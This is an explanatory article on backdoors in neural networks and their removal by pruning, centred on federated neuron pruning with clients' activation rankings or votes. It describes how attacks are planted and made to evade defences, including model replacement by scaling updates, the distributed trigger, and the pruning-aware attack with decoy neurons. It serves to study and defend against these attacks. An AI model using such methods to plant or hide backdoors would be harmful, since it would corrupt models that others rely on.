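# Federated neuron pruning: removing backdoors from jointly trained models with client activation reports

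## Federated learning, backdoors and how a defence is measured

Federated neuron pruning is a method for removing hidden malicious behaviour from a neural network that many parties have trained together. Each party reports which neurons respond least to its own data, and a coordinating server deletes those neurons. Wu, Zhu and colleagues proposed the method in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2020), for settings where the server cannot inspect the training data and some participants may be hostile. They built on work from 2017 and 2018 which found that malicious behaviour often sits in neurons that barely respond to ordinary inputs. Researchers have since studied how much pruning reduces accuracy when participants hold different kinds of data, and whether an attacker who knows about the pruning can put the malicious behaviour in neurons that will not be deleted.

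### One round of federated averaging

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights, and training changes those weights until the outputs match the labels on a set of examples. The examples are ordinarily stored in one place, but federated learning leaves them with their owners. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) focuses on phones, which hold photos and typed messages that are useful for training but private.

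Their algorithm, federated averaging, runs in rounds. The server picks a random fraction of the data holders, the clients, and sends them the current global model, whose weights at round $t$ are $w_t$. Each chosen client trains that model on its own examples for a few passes and returns its own version, $w^i_{t+1}$. The server then averages the versions, counting client $i$ in proportion to its $n_i$ examples out of the $n$ that the chosen clients hold between them:

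$$w_{t+1}=\sum_i \frac{n_i}{n}\,w^i_{t+1}$$

The server sends out the result as the global model for the next round. Averaging the weights of separately trained networks can produce a bad model, as McMahan and colleagues found with two digit recognisers that had started from different random weights. When both had started from the same weights, the average did better on the full training set than either network alone. Federated averaging gives all clients a common starting point in every round.

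So the server receives weights, or equivalently an update, meaning the difference between a client's version and the global model it started from. The examples never leave the client. Much of the research on attacks uses a simpler rule in which all $N$ clients count equally:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(w^i_{t+1}-w_t\right)$$

In *BackFed*, a benchmark of attacks and defences, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) give a security reason for equal counting. Under the proportional rule, a malicious client could gain influence by exaggerating the size of its dataset. Wu and colleagues also use the equal rule, and they have every client take part in every round.

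### When clients hold different data

If someone dealt out all the examples to clients at random, each client would hold a small sample that resembles the whole. The data would then be IID, short for independent and identically distributed. Real clients have non-IID data, because one person photographs dogs and another photographs receipts, so a model that fits one client may fit the population badly.

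McMahan and colleagues tested an extreme case on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They sorted the training images by digit, cut them into 200 shards of 300 images and gave two shards to each of 100 clients, so most clients had images of only two digits. A small network needed more than 200 rounds to reach 99% accuracy on this split, compared with about 20 on shuffled data.

Experiments on pruning mostly simulate non-IID data in one of two ways. In the K-label distribution, which Wu and colleagues use, each client receives data from K randomly assigned classes. With ten digits, K = 10 gives every client all the digits in roughly equal numbers, while K = 1 gives each client a single digit. In their MNIST runs with ten clients, the model trained more slowly at K = 3, where the data is more skewed, than at K = 7, but the attack succeeded in fewer rounds.

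The other method draws each client's class proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of shares that add up to one. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, write the draw as $q\sim\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha p)$. Here $p$ holds the class shares in the whole population, $q$ holds one client's shares, and the concentration parameter $\alpha$ sets how closely $q$ follows $p$. A very large $\alpha$ gives all clients nearly the same class shares, and as $\alpha$ approaches zero each client ends up with one class. With ten equally common classes, any one class makes up 10% of a client's data on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.09/(\alpha+1)}$, or about 3 percentage points at $\alpha=100$ and 21 at $\alpha=1$.

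Hsu and colleagues gave 100 clients 500 images each from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Accuracy fell as $\alpha$ shrank, most sharply when each client held images from close to a single class. In the most skewed settings, plain federated averaging reached 30.1% accuracy. Adding momentum, a running accumulation of past updates, to the server's updates raised that to 76.9%.

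A K-label client has no examples of the missing classes, whereas a Dirichlet client at moderate $\alpha$ usually has a few examples of most classes. This difference matters for pruning because a client cannot report a neuron as useful for a class it has never seen. Comparing results across papers also requires care. Dao and colleagues found backdoor studies that used $\alpha$ values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, with different numbers of attackers and different rules for when the attackers take part.

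### Backdoors and the two measurements

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that makes a model give an attacker's chosen label whenever a particular pattern, the trigger, is present. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, trained a US road sign classifier that classified stop signs as speed-limit signs when they had a sticker on them. To plant a backdoor, the attacker adds copies of training images with the trigger pasted in and the label changed, then trains the network on these together with the ordinary images so that it learns both tasks. Accuracy on ordinary signs fell by less than one percentage point, so a buyer would not have noticed the backdoor by checking the model on a validation set, which contains no triggered images.

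A trigger can be a feature of an unaltered picture rather than something pasted onto it. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) call this a semantic backdoor. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, they made a model label cars as birds if the cars were green or had racing stripes.

Two numbers, clean accuracy and attack success rate, describe a backdoored model and any attempt to repair it. In an invented example, the test set has 10,000 digit images, 1,000 of each digit, and the attacker's target label is "1". If the model classifies 9,820 of the untouched images correctly, its clean accuracy is 98.2%. To measure the attack, the experimenter adds the trigger to the 9,000 images that are not ones and counts how many the model labels "1". If the count is 8,910, the attack success rate is 99%. If the pruned model then classifies 9,650 untouched images correctly and labels 180 of the triggered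 images "1", pruning has reduced clean accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, to 96.5%, and the attack success rate by 97 points, to 2%.

Papers differ on whether to exclude images that already belong to the target class when measuring attack success. *DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020) excludes them. In one test, Bagdasaryan and colleagues include them, and report a failed attack as 10% success because a tenth of the images were already birds. Wu and colleagues measure only the share of images of one victim digit that the model classifies as one target digit.

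Attack success and clean accuracy don't mean much unless they are read together. In one of their MNIST runs, Xie and colleagues poisoned every example in the attacker's training batches, and the resulting model gave the target label to every input. Attack success was 100%, but clean accuracy was about 10%, too low for anyone to deploy the model. A defence can fail in the opposite way, lowering attack success by damaging the network so badly that it can no longer recognise digits either.

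Experimenters can compute both numbers because they have the trigger. A real server does not have the trigger, so it can measure only clean accuracy while it prunes, and it has to decide when to stop without being able to check whether the backdoor is gone.

### Getting a backdoor through the average

A malicious client that trains on triggered images and submits the result unaltered usually achieves little, because the server divides its contribution by N and later rounds of honest training erase what is left. Bagdasaryan and colleagues overcame this with a method they call model replacement.

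Let the attacker be client $m$, and let $x$ be the backdoored model it wants the server to end up with. Setting $w_{t+1}=x$ in the equal-weight rule and solving for the attacker's own submission gives

$$w^m_{t+1}=w_t+N(x-w_t)-\sum_{i\neq m}\left(w^i_{t+1}-w_t\right)$$

The last term is the sum of the honest updates, which the attacker cannot see. Once the global model has nearly converged, however, those updates point in different directions and largely cancel. Dropping the term leaves

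$$w^m_{t+1}\approx w_t+N(x-w_t)$$

The attacker multiplies its update by N to cancel the server's division by N. For example, if there are ten clients and the attacker wants to move a weight in the global model from 0.50 to 0.53, submitting 0.53 would move the average by only 0.003. The attacker instead multiplies the change of 0.03 by ten and submits 0.80, which moves the average by the full 0.03.

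Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients and a scaling factor of 100. One attacker in one round raised the success rate on the backdoor task to almost 100% without affecting the main task. The rate then fell gradually as honest clients kept training. In repeated attacks, an attacker who controlled 1% of the clients and scaled their updates did as well as one who controlled 20% and only poisoned their data.

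The full factor of N is an upper limit. Honest updates do not cancel out early in training, so Wu and colleagues let the factor vary between 1 and N. They needed larger values when the clients' data were more alike. Xie and colleagues found that a larger factor made the backdoor last longer but made the update easier to detect by its size. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, a factor of 110 also reduced clean accuracy to 2.75% in the round of the attack.

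They introduced the distributed backdoor attack, which divides the trigger among malicious clients. In a centralised attack, every malicious client trains on the same complete pattern. In the distributed attack, four malicious clients each train on a different fragment, for instance one of four short bars of white pixels, all with the same target label. No client trains on the complete pattern, but the attacker uses it at test time. On MNIST, 50 rounds after the attack, the distributed version still succeeded on 89% of triggered images, compared with 21% for the centralised one. The distributed attack also got past two defensive aggregation rules, RFA and FoolsGold. RFA replaces the server's average with an approximate geometric median, which outliers move less, but the fragment updates lay closer to that median than the centralised attacker's did. FoolsGold gives less weight to clients whose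 updates resemble one another. It tended to give each fragment attacker less weight than the single centralised attacker, but their combined weight was larger.

Later evidence weakens this result. Dao and colleagues compared distributed and ordinary fixed triggers with the same number of pixels, and let the server choose clients at random, so the four fragments seldom arrived together. Over the last 30 rounds of the attack on CIFAR-10, the distributed trigger averaged 37.8% success and the fixed trigger 58.2%. On FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters divided by writer, the figures were 0.2% and 65.2%. When they restored participation conditions like those of the 2020 experiments, the distributed attack again became stronger and more durable. Wu and colleagues tested pruning against this attack with every client present in every round, which favours the attacker.

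### What a neuron is, and what pruning removes

The networks in these experiments are mostly convolutional. A convolutional layer receives a stack of two-dimensional grids of numbers, which for the first layer are the colour planes of the image, and passes small filters over them. Each filter produces one grid, called a channel or feature map, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. The same filter weights apply at every position, so it makes sense to treat the whole channel as one unit.

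Wu and colleagues do so and call each channel a neuron. A layer with C output channels has C neurons, and the activation of a neuron on one image is the sum of its grid over height and width. A client with $n$ images averages this over all of them:

$$a_c=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_{h,w} z_{c,h,w}(x_j)$$

where $z_{c,h,w}(x_j)$ is the output of channel $c$ at position $(h,w)$ for image $x_j$. A dormant neuron is one for which this average is low on clean inputs. In their larger MNIST network the last convolutional layer has 50 neurons, so a client's knowledge of that layer comes down to 50 numbers.

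Removing a neuron affects two layers. Li, Kadav and colleagues (2016) explain in *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets* that deleting a filter also removes its feature map and the slice of every filter in the next layer that applies to that map. If three successive layers have 64 channels each and the filters are 3 by 3, pruning one channel of the middle layer removes 576 weights from that layer and another 576 from the next. If the next layer is fully connected, as it often is after the last convolution, its weights for the deleted feature map are also removed.

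Li and colleagues pruned networks to make them faster, not more secure. They ranked filters by the sum of their absolute weights, which requires no data, and removed those with the smallest sums. In VGG-16, a widely used image network, this cut 64% of the parameters and 34% of the arithmetic on CIFAR-10. After retraining, the error was 6.60%, against 6.75% before pruning. A trained network can evidently have a good deal of spare capacity, and pruning is used as a defence in the hope that the backdoor is in that spare capacity.

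### Why filtering during training leaves work to do

An alternative defence is to reject malicious updates before the server averages them, but they are hard to identify because honest updates from non-IID clients also vary widely. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that federated learning is meant to exploit unusual data, so the server should accept models that diverge from the current one. An attacker who knows how the detector works can also add a penalty to its training objective that keeps its update within the range of honest ones. Some systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the combined result, so the server cannot inspect individual updates.

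Recent tests show how hard it is to identify malicious updates. Dao and colleagues tested FLAME, a defence that clusters updates, clips them and adds noise, on CIFAR-10 with a fixed trigger. Only 4.1% of the updates it flagged were malicious, and it caught 11.5% of all malicious updates. Flagging at random would have been more precise, since at least one update in ten was malicious in the rounds they counted. Multi-Krum, which keeps the updates closest to the majority, reached 83% on both measures, but the experimenters had supplied the expected number of attackers in each round.

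Filtering has since improved. *FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) compares updates only in the layers where clients' updates differ most, then re-examines suspect clients before rejecting them. It wrongly flags fewer than 10% of honest clients, compared with 31 to 32% for the nearest comparably effective method, and keeps attack success below 2.1% on all the datasets and attacks tested. The server must still be able to read each client's update, and more than half the clients must be honest.

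Repairing a model after training does not require identifying the attacker. Wu, Yang and colleagues, in *Toward Cleansing Backdoored Neural Networks in Federated Learning*, the later conference version of the 2020 work, also favour repair because retraining a federated model takes a great deal of time and energy, and because a repair can be combined with any earlier filtering. The server must still find out which neurons to remove. Since it holds none of the training data, it has to rely on reports from the clients, and the attacker may be among them.

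## Pruning dormant neurons in a single model, 2017 to 2018

Removing a backdoor by deleting dormant neurons was first proposed for a simpler setting, in which a customer pays an outside company to train a model. The customer cannot watch the training, but receives the finished weights and has some clean data to test them on. Gu and colleagues studied this setting in 2017. They planted backdoors in networks, then examined which neurons detected the trigger.

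### Neurons that respond only to the trigger

The customer has fixed the network's architecture, so the attacker can't add a second network to detect the trigger and override the first one's output. Instead, the attacker has to fit the trigger detector into the existing neurons by changing their weights. In a digit recogniser, Gu and colleagues saw that some filters in the first convolutional layer had become dedicated to the trigger, a bright pixel or a small pattern of pixels in the corner of the image.

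They found no such filters in the road sign detector. They attributed this partly to the signs, and therefore the stickers on them, appearing at many sizes and angles. But when they averaged the last convolutional layer's activations separately over clean images and images with the sticker, they found three groups of neurons that were active only when the sticker was present. The sticker did not affect the other neurons.

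They also amplified the three groups by multiplying the neurons' input weights by a factor $k$. Then, as a customer might, they retrained the final layers to recognise Swedish signs and left the convolutional layers unchanged. With $k=1$, the Swedish model was 74.9% accurate on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. With $k=100$, the figures were 59.4% and 30.8%. Accuracy fell about twice as much on triggered signs as on clean ones, which is better evidence that these neurons carried the backdoor than the activation maps alone. The fall on clean signs suggests that the neurons were also somewhat active on ordinary images.

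In a 2019 journal version, Gu and colleagues call these backdoor neurons. The term is useful for any neuron that helps recognise the trigger or produce the attacker's label. Pruning by activation can be expected to work only when such neurons are dormant on clean inputs, which they may not be.

### Deleting the quietest neurons first

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, turned the observation into a defence. They assumed a strong attacker, who controls the training data and the training procedure and can even set weights by hand. The attacker cannot change the architecture and does not have the customer's validation data. The customer then proceeds as follows:

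1. Run the clean validation inputs through the network and record the average activation of each neuron.
2. Delete the neuron with the lowest average and measure accuracy on the validation data again.
3. Continue in increasing order of average activation, and stop when accuracy falls below a threshold chosen in advance.

Liu and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional layer, because later layers encode features sparsely and deleting a neuron there has a larger effect. The method takes little computation because the customer only has to run the network, not train it.

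They found that pruning goes through roughly three phases. The first neurons pruned are active on neither clean nor triggered inputs, so removing them changes nothing. The next neurons respond to the trigger but not to clean inputs, so removing them lowers attack success while clean accuracy holds. Finally, the defender starts removing neurons that the model needs for clean inputs, clean accuracy drops, and pruning stops.

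Suppose a layer has ten neurons: five are always idle, two detect the trigger and three recognise clean features. A defender who starts at 98% accuracy on clean inputs might record 98% after each of the first seven deletions and 90% after the eighth. The seventh deletion removed the backdoor, but clean accuracy did not change at that point. The drop at the eighth shows that the defender has reached neurons needed for clean inputs, and stopping there removes the backdoor only if the backdoor neurons came earlier in the order.

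### Tests on faces, speech and traffic signs

Liu and colleagues reproduced three published attacks. In the first, a face recogniser trained on 1,283 people classified anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as one chosen person. In the second, a noise pattern made a spoken-digit recogniser output the next digit up. This attack was weaker than the others from the start, succeeding on 77% of recordings with the noise. The third was an untargeted version of the road sign attack, in which a sticky note made the detector give either of the two wrong labels.

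The backdoors disappeared abruptly after the defender had deleted between 68% and 82% of the neurons in the layer, when clean accuracy was still close to its original level. When the defender stopped pruning once accuracy had fallen by more than 4%, attack success dropped from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

The traffic sign figure measures something different from the other two. Because the attacker wanted any wrong label, Liu and colleagues defined attack success as the proportional loss of accuracy when the trigger is present:

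$$1-\frac{A_{\text{backdoor}}}{A_{\text{clean}}}$$

where the two terms are accuracy on triggered and on clean signs. A harmless network can score above zero on this measure if the sticky note makes signs harder to read. In the original experiments of Gu and colleagues, a network without a backdoor was 90.0% accurate on clean signs and 82.0% accurate on signs with the sticker, which works out at 9%. So 35% overstates how much of the backdoor was left, though most of it probably was backdoor.

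### The pruning-aware attack

An attacker who expects this defence can try to put the backdoor in neurons that the customer will not delete. Liu and colleagues designed such an attack themselves. The attacker trains the network on clean data, prunes its dormant neurons as the customer would, and then retrains the smaller network on poisoned data. Because the dormant neurons are gone, the network has to learn the trigger with the neurons it uses for clean inputs. If it cannot learn both tasks, the attacker puts a neuron back and trains again.

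The customer would notice missing neurons, so the attacker finally restores the deleted ones with their old weights. The attacker also lowers their biases, the constants added to each neuron's input, enough to keep them inactive under the usual ReLU activation function, which outputs zero for any negative input. These decoys are the least active neurons in the layer, so the customer deletes them first, which has no effect on the backdoor. The customer then starts deleting neurons needed for clean inputs, accuracy falls, and the stopping rule ends the defence. The decoys are hard to spot because they have the weights that honest training would have given them, and they would have been dormant then too.

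One neuron can serve both the normal task and the backdoor because its output can be any number from zero upwards, so the strength of its activation can carry information. Suppose a neuron outputs about 2 on clean images and 9 when the trigger is present. A neuron in the next layer that subtracts 6 and applies ReLU will output 0 on clean images and 3 on triggered ones. It therefore detects the trigger using a neuron that is also active on clean images. Liu and colleagues suggest that a backdoor could also work by suppressing neurons that clean inputs activate.

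In the face network, about 84% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer stayed dormant on both clean and triggered images, which activated the same remaining neurons. The attack confined all the activity to 15% of the layer in the speech network and 3% in the traffic sign network. Before any defence, the face and speech networks were within half a percentage point of the ordinary backdoored networks in clean accuracy, and within about one point in attack success. The traffic sign network lost more, with clean accuracy of 82.0% instead of 84.9% and attack success of about 90% instead of 99%.

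Pruning no longer worked on any of the three networks. In the face network, clean accuracy had already fallen below 23% by the time attack success began to fall. In the speech network, the two fell together, and reducing attack success to 13% lowered clean accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% for the ordinary attack. In the traffic sign network, clean accuracy fell while attack success stayed high.

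This attacker controlled the whole training process and could prune and rebuild the network. A malicious client in federated learning only contributes updates to a model that others are also training, so researchers had to test separately whether it could do the same.

### Why retraining helps

Liu and colleagues responded by adding fine-tuning, a short period of further training on the customer's clean data. Fine-tuning alone is not a dependable defence, because training changes a weight in proportion to its effect on the error. If a ReLU neuron outputs zero on every clean input, small changes to its incoming weights leave the output at zero, and its outgoing weights multiply zero. None of these weights affects the error, so fine-tuning leaves them unchanged and the backdoor survives.

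Fine-pruning prunes first and fine-tunes afterwards. Against the ordinary attack, pruning deletes the dormant backdoor neurons, and fine-tuning recovers the clean accuracy lost in the process. Against the pruning-aware attack, pruning deletes only the decoys and leaves the backdoor in neurons that clean inputs activate. Fine-tuning can change the weights of those neurons, which disrupts the backdoor.

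The table gives the results that Liu and colleagues report. Each cell shows clean accuracy followed by attack success, in per cent.

| Network | Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | Ordinary | 97.8 / 100.0 | 97.8 / 0.0 | 97.8 / 0.0 |
| Face | Pruning-aware | 97.4 / 99.8 | 97.8 / 0.0 | 97.7 / 0.0 |
| Speech | Ordinary | 99.0 / 77.0 | 99.0 / 43.5 | 98.8 / 2.0 |
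| Speech | Pruning-aware | 98.8 / 78.0 | 98.8 / 52.0 | 98.6 / 0.0 |
| Traffic signs | Ordinary | 84.9 / 99.1 | 85.7 / 92.1 | 87.3 / 28.8 |
| Traffic signs | Pruning-aware | 82.0 / 89.9 | 87.2 / 41.9 | 87.4 / 36.6 |

Fine-pruning never reduced clean accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points, and it increased clean accuracy on traffic signs. The remaining 28.8% attack success on traffic signs means the detector correctly labelled about 62% of signs with the sticky note, up from less than 1% before the defence.

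Some results do not fit the explanation. Fine-tuning alone removed the ordinary backdoor from the face network, although dormant neurons should have protected the backdoor. Some of the backdoor neurons may have been slightly active on clean faces, which would be enough for training to change them. In the speech network, fine-tuning alone did worse against the pruning-aware attack than against the ordinary one, although training should have been able to change the neurons that carried the pruning-aware backdoor. The evidence for combining pruning with fine-tuning comes from the speech and traffic sign networks, where fine-pruning did better than fine-tuning alone against both attacks.

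Liu and colleagues did not rule out an attack that could survive their defense. Fine-tuning starts from weights that the attacker has chosen, and an attacker might find weights from which clean training leads to a nearby solution that still contains the backdoor. Liu and colleagues suggested adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning. Enough noise would certainly erase the backdoor, since in the limit it amounts to training from scratch, but they left open how much would be needed.

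### How fine-pruning has fared since

In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that fine-pruning was among the three most popular baselines. They also found that researchers had considered an attacker who adapts to the defence for only about 58% of the defences, as Liu and colleagues had done in 2018.

Fine-pruning still works against the kind of trigger it was designed for. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, used CIFAR-10 and counted a backdoor as removed if attack success ended at 5% or less. Fine-pruning removed a BadNets backdoor in all eleven of their training runs. But fine-pruning, fine-tuning and a third repair method, NAD, together succeeded in 1 of 69 attempts against four other attacks, including one that blends a trigger image into the whole picture.

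In a separate set of eight BadNets models, Xu and colleagues varied how much they pruned before retraining. Pruning 10% of the neurons removed the backdoor from three models, and pruning 20% removed it from all eight. Pruning 40% brought no further benefit and raised the average loss of clean accuracy from 1.1 to 3.4 percentage points.

Backdoor neurons can also overlap with clean ones without any effort by the attacker. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) tests pruning against clean-label attacks, in which the attacker alters training inputs but leaves their labels correct. It uses spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in pulses, and prunes neurons in order of firing rate until clean accuracy has fallen by four points. In three of the test settings, attack success did not change. The largest falls elsewhere were 25 and 28 points, but they varied so much between runs that they may have been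 chance. The paper's explanation is that the network learned the trigger with neurons it already used for clean inputs, so there was no dormant neuron to delete. The experiment left out the fine-tuning step, so it is evidence only against pruning without fine-tuning.

Liu and colleagues also tested the defence only on convolutional networks with ReLU activations, and warned that it might not carry over to other architectures. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) observe that pruning defences mostly assume the channel structure of convolutional classifiers and do not extend cleanly to object detectors built on transformer networks.

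### What a federated server lacks

The customer in the 2018 experiments had clean data from the same distribution as the training data and could retrain the network alone. A federated server holds the global model's weights, so it can prune the model, but it usually lacks both such data and the ability to retrain the model alone.

Xu and colleagues applied fine-pruning to models that had not been attacked, so any loss of accuracy came from the defence itself. The loss was larger when less clean data was available: 3.8 percentage points with a clean-data budget of 1%, 2.2 with 5%, and 0.3 with all the data. The 1% budget was still enough to remove the backdoor from nine out of ten attacked models, so the shortage of data mainly lowered clean accuracy.

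The data must also be representative. A neuron might average 4.0 on images of sevens and 0.1 on all other digits. Its average is 0.49 on a balanced set of digits but only 0.1 on a set without sevens, where it looks dormant. A backdoor neuron that averages 0.2 on clean images would be pruned before this useful neuron if the balanced set were used, but after it if the set without sevens were used. Federated clients with non-IID data often lack examples of some classes in this way.

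Triggered images in the data cause the opposite error. If a tenth of the images contain the trigger, a neuron that outputs 10 on triggered images and 0 on clean ones will average 1.0, so it will no longer look dormant. Wu and colleagues point out that a federated server cannot rule out triggered images in the data.

Retraining a federated model also requires trusting the clients. In the 2018 experiments, the customer fine-tuned the network alone, on data the attacker had never touched, but a federated server has to ask the clients to do it. When Wu and colleagues had clients fine-tune a pruned model, attack success rose again along with clean accuracy, because the attackers took part in the retraining.

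## Clients rank their neurons and the server prunes, 2020

In their October 2020 preprint, Wu and colleagues had the clients measure neuron activations, which a federated server cannot measure itself. Each client measures how active each neuron is on its own images and sends the server a short summary. The server combines the summaries into one order for pruning the neurons. That order depends on the clients' data and honesty, so much of the design limits how far any one client can change it.

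### From local averages to a pruning order

Pruning starts once training has finished. As in fine-pruning, it is confined to the last convolutional layer.

1. The server sends the finished global model to the clients.
2. Each client runs its training images through the model, without changing any weights, and computes the average activation of each neuron in the layer.
3. The client sorts the neurons by these averages and sends the server either a ranking or a set of votes.
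4. The server averages the rankings or votes across clients and sorts the neurons by the result.
5. The server deletes neurons one after another, starting with the least active, and checks clean accuracy on a small validation set as it goes. It stops when accuracy drops too far.

In rank aggregation, client $i$ gives rank 1 to its least active neuron and rank $C$ to its most active, where $C$ is the number of neurons in the layer. The server computes the mean rank of each neuron $c$ over all $N$ clients and deletes neurons in increasing order of it:

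$$R_c=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}R_{i,c},\qquad R_{i,c}\in\{1,\dots,C\}$$

(The text and figures of the two versions of the paper disagree about which end of the ranking is which, but the least active neuron always goes first.)

In majority voting, the server first announces a pruning rate $p$. Each client votes 0, for deletion, on the fraction $p$ of neurons that are least active on its data, and votes 1 on the rest. The server then computes the share of clients that want to keep each neuron, and deletes those with the lowest share first:

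$$V_c=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}V_{i,c},\qquad V_{i,c}\in\{0,1\},\qquad \sum_{c=1}^{C}V_{i,c}=(1-p)\,C$$

A diagram in the 2022 conference paper by Wu and colleagues shows a client with five neurons whose average activations are 0.52, 0.83, 0.17, 0.79 and 0.04. Ranked from least to most active, the neurons are 3, 5, 2, 4 and 1. This client is A in the table. Clients B and C are invented, and all three are honest.

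| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client A's ranks | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Client B's ranks | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Client C's ranks | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Mean rank | 2.67 | 4.67 | 2.33 | 4.33 | 1.00 |
| Share of votes to keep, at a 40% pruning rate | 0.67 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 0 |

At a pruning rate of 40%, each client votes to delete two neurons. Clients A and B choose neurons 5 and 3, while C chooses 5 and 1. Both methods delete neuron 5 first, then 3, then 1. Client C alone would have deleted neuron 1 before neuron 3, but A and B outweigh it.

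For the last two neurons, mean ranks put neuron 4 before neuron 2, while the votes leave them tied. Ties are common in voting because $N$ clients can produce only $N+1$ different shares. With ten clients, for example, 50 neurons have only eleven possible shares among them, so the server needs another way to order tied neurons.

The pruning rate sets how many neurons each client votes to prune. The server then deletes neurons in the clients' combined order until accuracy drops, so the pruning rate alone doesn't determine how many it deletes.

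### Why clients send ranks instead of activations

In the simplest design, clients would send their average activations to the server, which would average them. Wu and colleagues rejected this because the averages may reveal something about a client's images and because a malicious client can distort the result by sending an extreme number, much as it does when it scales up a model update.

Suppose a malicious fourth client joins the three in the example and wants to protect neuron 5. If clients sent activations, the attacker could report 100 for that neuron. The average would then be at least 25, and neuron 5 would look like the most active in the layer. With ranks, the attacker can report at most 5, which raises the mean rank from 1 to 2.

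With $C$ neurons and $N$ clients, one client can change a neuron's mean rank by at most $(C-1)/N$, which is 4.9 places for 50 neurons and ten clients. Wu and colleagues worried that this limit grows with the number of neurons, and offered voting as the safer method because one client can change a vote share by only $1/N$. But with ten clients, each can move a neuron by one tenth of the full range of possible values under either method. Voting does simplify the attacker's options, since a client can only vote for or against keeping a neuron.

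*FRL* (Mozaffari, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2021) applies the same reasoning to training itself. It starts from a network whose random weights stay fixed. Clients rank the connections by usefulness, the server combines the rankings, and the top-ranked half becomes the model. A client ranking four connections can send only 24 possible messages, whereas one sending four ordinary weights can choose any four 32-bit numbers.

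On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of the ranking method fell from 85.3% to 79.0% when 10% of clients were malicious. Under ordinary training, the same share of attackers reduced accuracy to 58.8% when the server used Multi-Krum and to 56.3% when it used trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values of each weight before averaging. This supports the idea that ranks restrict an attacker. But the attackers in these tests wanted to lower overall accuracy, which takes a large disturbance. An attacker who wants to save a backdoor from pruning may only need to move a few neurons a few places in the ranking.

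### What a ranking can still reveal

All clients rank the neurons of the same model, so any difference between two honest rankings comes from the clients' data. *SAFARI* (2022), a method for training sparse models over unreliable connections, makes a similar argument about pruning masks, which record the weights a client would keep. For a given starting network, the mask depends only on the network's weights and the client's data.

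A client's ranking is most likely to leak which classes the client holds. In *Federated Unlearning via Class-Discriminative Pruning*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021) examined a VGG-16 network trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. One channel in the thirteenth convolutional layer responded to heads. Another responded to printed text and was mostly inactive on pictures of cats and dogs. A client with no pictures of text would rank the text channel low.

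Wang and colleagues used such differences to make a federated model forget a class. Clients upload each channel's average activation for each class, and the server deletes the channels most specific to the class it wants to remove. In a 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, this lowered accuracy on the chosen class from 91.5% to 0%. Accuracy on the other nine classes also fell, from 83.3% to 20.8%, and recovered only after retraining. The deleted channels evidently carried information about other classes too, so a neuron's rank can suggest which classes a client has but can't prove it.

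Vahidian, Morafah and Lin (2021) provide more indirect evidence in *Personalized Federated Learning by Structured and Unstructured Pruning under Data Heterogeneity*. They let each client prune its own copy of the model and found that clients with overlapping labels ended up with similar subnetworks. A server might similarly be able to group clients by class by comparing their votes. However, these clients decided what to prune based on their trained weights, not on activations as in federated neuron pruning.

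Recent attacks estimate class proportions from other kinds of summary. *Unveiling Client Privacy Leakage from Public Dataset Usage in Federated Distillation* (2025) studies a form of federated learning in which clients share their models' outputs on public images instead of sharing model weights. A malicious server averages one client's outputs to estimate the proportion of each class in that client's private data. *Fed-Listing* (2026) estimates class proportions from the parameters that clients share when they train graph neural networks, which work on data such as social networks. For this attack, the server also needs an auxiliary dataset that resembles the clients' data.

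Neither attack uses activation rankings, so it is still unknown how accurately a server could infer a client's classes from one. The size of the message does limit how much it can reveal. Fifty activations stored as 32-bit numbers take up 1,600 bits, while a ranking of 50 neurons contains at most about 214 bits of information and a vote to delete 20 of them at most about 45. Wu and colleagues therefore consider voting the more private method. However, a server that asks for votes at several pruning rates can recover part of the ranking. For example, votes at 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% sort a client's neurons into six groups by activity.

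The privacy risk of sharing rankings depends on what the server already receives. In ordinary federated averaging, it receives every client's full model update, which reveals far more than a list of 50 ranks. With secure aggregation, it receives only the combined update, so individual rankings would leak new information. Both formulas need only sums over clients, so secure aggregation could in principle hide the rankings too. But unless the protocol also checked each submission, a malicious client could send huge numbers instead of a ranking, which would remove the protection that ranks were meant to give.

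### Communication rounds, and servers without validation data

Rank aggregation takes one round of communication if the server has validation data. The clients receive the model, run their images through it once and reply with one number per neuron. Wu and colleagues point out that because this is much less work than training, the server could ask more clients to take part in pruning than took part in training. In their timing tests, pruning took about the same time on all three image datasets, while training time rose sharply with the size of the model.

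Reducing message size matters less in federated neuron pruning than in *FRL*, where clients exchange rankings in every round. Mozaffari and colleagues report that FRL uses 26.2 megabytes of communication per client on CIFAR-10, compared with 40.2 for federated averaging. In federated neuron pruning, each client sends its ranking only once, in a few dozen bytes, and almost all the communication comes from sending out the model.

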